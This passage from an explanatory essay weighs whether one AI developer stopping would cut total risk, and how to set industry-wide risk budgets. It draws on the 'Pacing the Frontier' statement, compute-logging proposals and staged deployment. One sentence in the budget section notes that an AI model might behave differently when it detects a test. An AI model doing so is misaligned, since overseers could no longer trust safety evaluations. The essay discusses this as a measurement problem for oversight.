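Whether stopping helps depends partly on where the users go. Suppose a careful developer handles 40 million tasks a year with one serious failure per million, and its rivals handle 60 million with two per million. Together they cause 160 failures. If the careful developer stops, its 40 failures disappear, but every task that moves to a rival brings twice the risk:

| Share of the careful developer's tasks that move to rivals | Total failures |
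|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 50% | 160 |
| 25% | 140 |
| 0% | 120 |

The break-even share is the careful developer's failure rate divided by its rivals' rate, in this case 50%. A developer only slightly safer than its rivals therefore has a weak argument for continuing, because stopping would raise total risk only if almost all its users switched to those rivals. If it is ten times safer, stopping raises total risk once more than a tenth of its users switch.

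The calculation leaves out how a developer that keeps going can speed up the race, by giving its rivals a reason to hurry and showing them what is possible. This makes staying in the race more harmful. But the developer may also do safety research that others adopt, and it keeps some influence over regulation. Anthropic counted such benefits when it concluded in February that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Neither the added harm nor the benefits have been measured, and a company that earns billions by staying in the race is not well placed to judge them.

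Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by continuing whatever the others do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

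Critics reply that the companies are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists this objection with complaints that the statement is naive about China and would help the largest companies write their own rules. The Future of Life Institute adds that the companies' calls for restraint depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and that no company has offered to stop first. The companies also haven't defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

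The critics are right that conditions like these require almost nothing of a company until someone else acts. Anthropic also doesn't seem to be merely keeping up with its rivals. Its compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, though from a smaller base. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its stock market filing as a plan to automate AI research, backed by the claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The same fear of losing therefore justifies both refusing to stop alone and speeding up.

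But the critics' point doesn't prove that one developer stopping on its own would reduce total risk. In the misuse example above, it wouldn't, however sincere the developer. The stronger criticism is that a developer has many options between stopping completely and continuing at full speed. It could delay its most dangerous product, limit what its agents may do or publish the figures needed for a joint agreement, and its rivals would gain little from any of these.

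An agreement might also start in one country. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, moving first is less of a disadvantage than the developers suggest, at least for a country that leads.

### Limits on the total

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want developers to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones tied to risk. Nuclear power shows how much such a threshold would have to tighten as an industry grows. American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors, each just meeting that benchmark, would expect one such accident a century. With 1,000 reactors it would expect one a decade, and each reactor would have to be ten times safer to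 keep the expected total at one a century.

The equivalent for AI would start from the total and work backwards. Suppose that a government accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from all developers combined:

| | Yearly limit per developer | Limit per agent task, at 1 billion tasks per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 trillion |
| 10 developers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

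Limits that tighten in this way would keep total risk from rising as the number of companies and the amount of use grow. No developer's current framework includes such limits.

It is hard to check whether a developer is keeping within a safety budget. Nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. Nobody can do that for an AI model that might behave differently when it detects a test. A developer that claimed a risk of one in 50,000 could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing.

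Governments could limit things that are easier to count. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute and disclose how much goes to research that advances capabilities. In their example, an agreement cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

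If an agreement limits only the share of compute used for research, the total used for research can still grow. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 20% of its compute after about ten months would equal 66% of what it had at the start. To keep research below a fixed level, the agreement would have to limit the amount of compute or lower the share every year.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a monthly ceiling on risk, according to Gan. The ceiling limits how fast risk accumulates, but the total depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. At 0.1% a month, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 11%.

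Staged deployment can limit the total number of failures without anyone guessing the failure rate in advance, as long as failures are frequent enough to count. Suppose a regulator allows at most 30 serious failures a year from a new agent. The developer first runs one million tasks. If there are no serious failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three per million, so the regulator allows up to ten million tasks a year. If those also produce no serious failures, the bound falls to about 0.3 per million, and the regulator allows 100 million.

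If there are instead five failures in the ten million tasks, the 95% bound is about 1.05 per million, and the regulator allows only about 28 million tasks. The developer can expand further by making the agent safer and showing this with new data. Safety improvements would still lead to more use, but no faster than the developer could gather evidence for them.

A change to the model or its users would weaken the evidence from earlier stages. Staging also can't protect against a catastrophe that happens on the first failure, so the worst risks would still need limits on capability or access.

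Anthropic recommends that outside bodies oversee all relevant developers and decide whether each has made an adequate argument for safety. This would address the problem of careless rivals, but if the bodies judged each developer separately, the industry's total risk could still grow with every argument they accepted.
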